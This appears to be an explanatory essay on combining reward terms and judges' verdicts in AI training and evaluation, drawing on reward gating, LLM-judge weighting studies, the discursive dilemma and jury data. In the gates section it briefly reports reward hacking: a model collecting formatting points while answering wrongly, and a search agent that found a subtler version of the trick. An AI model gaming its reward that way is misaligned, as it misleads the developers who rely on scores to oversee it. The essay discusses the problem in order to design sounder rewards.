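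In *Mental-R1* (2026), which trains a model to assess mental health, whether correctness outweighs format depends on the sizes of two rewards. An output gains $\alpha$ for following the required format and loses $\alpha$ for breaking it. It also gains $\eta$ for a correct answer and loses $\eta$ for a wrong one. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scores $\eta - \alpha$, while a wrong answer in the right format scores $\alpha - \eta$, so correctness takes priority only if $\eta$ is larger than $\alpha$. *Mental-R1* sets $\eta$ higher for rarer labels and smaller datasets. If $\alpha$ fell between the values of $\eta$ for two labels, correctness would take priority for the rarer label and format for the more common one.

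Adding more terms to the reward helps, but developers still have to decide how to weight them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons, apparently because some of their facts were less relevant to the question. The researchers then added terms for detail and relevance, and the relevance term reduced this problem without removing it. With a heavy weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original and was still 22 points more precise, but its win rate was only 45.7%.

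### Gates and multiplied rewards

Some developers multiply the scores so that a wrong answer can't earn much from its other qualities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to collect points for formatting while getting problems wrong, because the two rewards were separate. Its developers fixed this by multiplying the format reward by correctness, so formatting made little difference to a wrong answer's score but still counted for correct ones. The same guide reports that a search agent later found a more sophisticated version of the trick. Its developers added a gate that counted rewards for good behaviour only when the agent had solved the task.

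Multiplying the tenant's scores gives 0.09 for Reply A and 0.475 for Reply B. This is the expected-value rule with the penalty for an error set to zero, so it treats a wrong deadline as worthless but harmless. Multiplication also fails when preference scores are negative, as the raw scores of reward models can be. If two replies both have a preference score of −1, one with a 0.95 chance of being correct gets −0.95 and one with a 0.10 chance gets −0.10, so the reply that is less likely to be correct scores higher. A developer has to move the scores onto a positive scale before multiplying.

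Another drawback of a strict gate is that it treats a reply with one small error like one that is wrong throughout, which affects what a model can learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a model writes four answers to a maths problem and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The training method compares each reward with the group's average and spread, which gives adjustments of 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. If a gate cut the half-right answer's reward to 0, the adjustments would become 1, −1, −1 and 1, and training would discourage that answer as strongly as the completely wrong one. If all four answers failed the gate, the model would learn nothing from them.

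Long replies are also more likely to fail because of the checker's own mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a reply with 28 true claims, about the average for a biography in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, has a 43% chance of failing a gate that requires every claim to pass. A reply that makes no factual claims can't fail, so the gate needs a separate test of whether the reply answered the question.

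A gate can also test the wrong thing. Amatya and colleagues scored the answers from each of their five factuality methods with every method's reward. The rewards' results conflicted with one another and with the benchmarks. FactGRPO's reward scored the answers of the model trained on it highest, but only because all the other models' answers failed its format check. A developer who saw only that ranking could easily mistake a difference in format for one in truthfulness.

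### Putting a price on an error

Of the three rules, only the expected-value rule specifies how sure the checker must be and why. It also divides the work as Jeffrey proposed in answer to Rudner. The checker supplies a probability, and somebody else decides how bad a mistake would be.

The threshold depends on the reply's value, $v$, as well as the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 2, a reply with a value of 0.9 needs a 69% chance of being correct, but a reply with a value of 0.5 needs 80%, because there is less to gain from accepting it. That is reasonable if the preference score measures usefulness. If it mostly measures charm, the rule will accept charming replies on weaker evidence, which is the problem the fact checker was supposed to solve. A safer choice is to base $v$ on how useful the correct information would be and use tone only to break ties.

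The rule also depends on the checker's probabilities being well calibrated. If the checker reports 0.75 for replies that are correct only 60% of the time, a reply worth 0.9 would pass the 0.69 threshold even though accepting it has an expected value of −0.26. A developer can at least test for this overconfidence.

No such test exists for the penalty. No measurement can show that a missed eviction deadline is worth −2 on a scale where a pleasant reply earns 0.9. A developer who uses a weighted sum makes the same judgment, but it is hidden in $w$, where people are less likely to question it.

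### Choosing bullets for the Denver police

In 1976, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described in *Science* an early attempt to divide the work this way. The Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which expand on impact. Supporters said the new bullets would stop attackers more reliably, and opponents feared terrible injuries. Because people were arguing about which bullet to buy, they mixed up disagreements about what the bullets did with disagreements about what the city should want.

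Hammond and Adelman separated the value judgments from the factual ones. City officials and other residents judged how much stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders should each matter. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on those three qualities but had no say over the weights. The city adopted the bullet that scored best in a weighted sum, with equal weight on each quality. It was a hollow-point that the experts thought had more stopping power than the standard round and was no worse on injuries or danger to bystanders.

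The weights may have mattered less than one would expect from the procedure, because a bullet that is better on one quality and no worse on the others beats the standard round under any positive weights. Much of the dispute seems to have come from the factual belief that more stopping power must mean worse injuries. Asking the experts about the two separately showed that this belief was wrong for at least one bullet.

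Separating facts from weights won't always resolve a dispute so easily. Reply A is warmer and Reply B is more accurate, so somebody still has to choose between them. In Denver, choosing which three qualities to compare was itself a judgment about what mattered. The comparison of bullets also left out the question of when officers should shoot, which ballistics experts couldn't settle.

### Judges that agree on the parts but pick different winners

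LLM judges also differ in how they weigh the same qualities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge picked an overall winner and, separately, the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

When two judges picked the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons. When they picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%. Both figures exclude two judges that were strongly influenced by which response came first, and count only definite answers that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order. For one pair of home workout plans, all 19 remaining judges found the second more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful, but the 19 split 11 to 8 on which was better.

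Cao and colleagues tested whether the judges picked different winners because they disagreed about some decisive attribute. They looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 attribute judgments in common and agreed on every one. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. The researchers then used each judge's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. The weights were stable for a given judge but varied between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, put more weight on empathy than on correctness. A developer who swaps one LLM judge for another may therefore unintentionally change how much empathy counts relative to correctness.

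Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's weights with new ones learned from reference labels, leaving the model and its attribute judgments unchanged. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per data source, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four models tested, although fine-tuning did better on three of them when it used all the training data. This is good evidence for setting weights explicitly, but the labels mostly recorded preferences, so a closer match to them doesn't mean the judges became more truthful.

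Agreement was much weaker on facts. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. Random answers would agree about half the time. Part of this is a selection effect, since judges who disagree about accuracy are more likely to pick different winners. A judge's overall preference might also have influenced its factual findings. Either way, changing the weights can't correct a wrong finding. If a judge wrongly finds that the notice allows 30 days, giving accuracy more weight will only increase Reply A's lead.

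### Three judges and two required facts

Developers often use several graders, hoping a majority will be right more often than any one of them. They then have to decide what the graders vote on. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the problem with three judges in a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

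| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the facts and the court applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable, but if they vote on the verdict, the defendant wins two to one. Each judge has reasoned correctly from their own findings. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

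The conflict can be starker with three required facts. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, even though a majority accepts each condition. Similarly, if three graders each find a different error in a reply to the tenant, all three will reject it, but majority votes on the individual claims will pass the reply.

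Juries that vote on both facts and guilt can run into this too. In Spain, at least seven of nine jurors must agree on each fact against the defendant, and at least seven must vote to convict. But if two facts get seven votes each, as few as five jurors may accept both.

List and Pettit proved that when the questions are logically connected, no voting method can simultaneously accept every possible combination of individual opinions, count all judges equally, treat every question the same way, always give an answer and never contradict itself. Voting on the facts gives up equal treatment of the questions, because judges vote on the facts and the verdict is derived from them. Voting only on the verdict avoids contradiction because the group takes no position on the facts.

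### Which vote finds the truth more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, asked which procedure is more likely to reach the correct verdict. An earlier version, *Democracy and Argument*, gives the formulas, which build on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under this theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right about a question, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

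Suppose each judge is right about each of the two facts 70% of the time, all errors are independent, and the four combinations of true and false facts are equally likely. The formulas then give these chances of a correct verdict.

| Number of judges | Voting on the facts | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 11 | 92% | 86% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 82% |
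| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 75% |

Voting on the verdict eventually gets worse because a judge has to be right about both facts to recognise a liable defendant. The chance of that is $0.7^2 = 0.49$, just under half, so a large enough panel will nearly always fail to find such a defendant liable. The panel finds nobody liable, which is correct in three of the four combinations. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (Christian List, 2006) compares such a panel to a medical test that always comes back negative, which can look accurate overall but never detects the disease.

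This collapse depends on each judge being right about each fact only 70% of the time. At 72%, each judge's chance of being right about both facts would be just over half, and the accuracy of both procedures would approach 100%.

Although the two procedures tie at three judges, they make different errors. When both facts are true, voting on the facts wrongly rejects the claim 39% of the time and voting on the verdict 52%. When only one is true, voting on the facts wrongly accepts the claim 17% of the time and voting on the verdict 11%. If the claim is that a reply is safe to send to the tenant, voting on the verdict sends fewer unsafe replies but rejects more safe ones. Which is better depends on how harmful each error is, as it did for a single grader.

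A panel can also reach the right verdict from wrong findings. If the contract was invalid and the defendant broke its terms, a panel that gets both facts wrong will still correctly find no liability. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that voting on the facts is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. With three judges in this example, voting on the facts gets both right 61% of the time, while voting on the verdict produces a majority of judges who are right about both facts only 49% of the time. The difference matters to a developer who plans to use the findings as well as the verdict, for instance to tell the model which claim to correct.

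Voting on the facts isn't always better. It relies on each judge being more likely than not to be right about each fact, and sometimes people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. List gives the example of experts inspecting a space shuttle. Most might correctly sense that it has a fault but blame different parts, so no part would get a majority against it and the shuttle would pass a part-by-part vote. Similarly, a grader might notice that a reply's advice doesn't make sense but not find the sentence at fault.

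### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

The largest gains in the table need dozens of independent judges, and LLM judges are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language questions that many people had also answered. Together, the judges gave about as much information as two independent votes, or 2.5 at most. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and the models may have interpreted them the same way, so the number of effective votes could be higher for plain facts such as a date on a notice.

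*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten models with downloadable weights, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. This is true even when all ten agree, because they can share a mistake as easily as a correct answer. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors, so choosing models from different companies may not help much.

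A standard formula shows why a bigger panel is a poor remedy:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges, $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the equivalent number of independent judges. At a correlation of about 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. In the two-fact example, five independent judges would be right about 85% of the time if they voted on the facts and 84% if they voted on the verdict. When errors are this correlated, the choice between the two procedures probably has only a small effect on overall accuracy, though it still affects which errors the panel makes.

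Shared errors can also mislead a developer comparing two chatbots. If ten judges each assess the same 100 pairs of replies, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating the votes as 1,000 separate observations can change the conclusion of a statistical test.

The formulas also assume that a judge's error about one fact is unrelated to its error about another. A grader that misreads the delivery date on the tenant's notice will probably also get the final day to respond wrong. A program that adds 10 days to the delivery date would share fewer of the grader's errors than another language model would.

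### Why the jurors' four answers went together

The special-verdict jurors in the maid's defamation case show how misleading that second assumption can be. *Diverging Decisions* reports how many of the 71 jurors gave each answer.

| Question | Answer needed for liability | Jurors who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employer make a defamatory statement? | Yes | 68% |
| Did it injure the maid? | Yes | 68% |
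| Did he act with malice or reckless disregard? | Yes | 49% |
| Was the statement true? | No | 83% |

If the answers were independent, about 19% of jurors would have given all four ($0.68 \times 0.68 \times 0.49 \times 0.83$), but 38% did. The gap arises because jurors tended to answer the first three questions the same way.

| Answers to the first three questions | Jurors | Number expected if independent |
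|---|---|---|
| All yes | 34 | 16 |
| Mixed | 18 | 51 |
| All no | 19 | 4 |

The wording of the form explains much of the pattern more simply than coherence-based reasoning does. The second and third questions ask about "the defamatory statement", so a juror who thinks that the employer made no such statement almost has to answer no to both. Among the 48 jurors who said yes to the first question, and so accepted that the statement was defamatory, answers to the other three combined almost as if they were unrelated. Independent answers would have produced about 25 findings of liability, and there were 27.

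The answers to the fourth question are also evidence against a general bias towards one side. A juror who favoured the employer should have been more willing to believe his accusation. Yet only 3 of the 23 jurors who said no to the first question believed it, compared with 8 of the 47 who said yes and answered the fourth. However, the missing jewellery had turned up in the employer's home, so even a sympathetic juror had little reason to believe him.

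Jurors may also have differed in how much proof they required. A strict juror would tend to say that neither side had proved anything, and 16 jurors did answer no to all four questions. Some jurors may have worked backwards from the result they wanted, since the form told them which answers led to damages. The small excess of 27 over 25 is little evidence of this, but the data can't rule it out, because a juror who wanted the employer to win needed only one "no", which would look like an ordinary doubt.

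The form may also have confused some jurors. Finding the employer liable required a yes to the first three questions and a no to the fourth, which switched the burden of proof to him. Six jurors answered yes to all four, so they found the statement defamatory, malicious and true. If all six misread the fourth question, the share who meant to find him liable was 46% instead of 38%, and part of the apparent effect of the special verdict came from a badly designed form.

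The jurors also came within one vote of the discursive dilemma. If they had voted as a single panel, clear majorities would have gone against the employer on three of the four questions. On the fourth, malice, 35 of the 71 said yes, one short of a majority. One more yes would have made him liable by majority vote on each question, even though about six in ten jurors would still have cleared him by their own answers.
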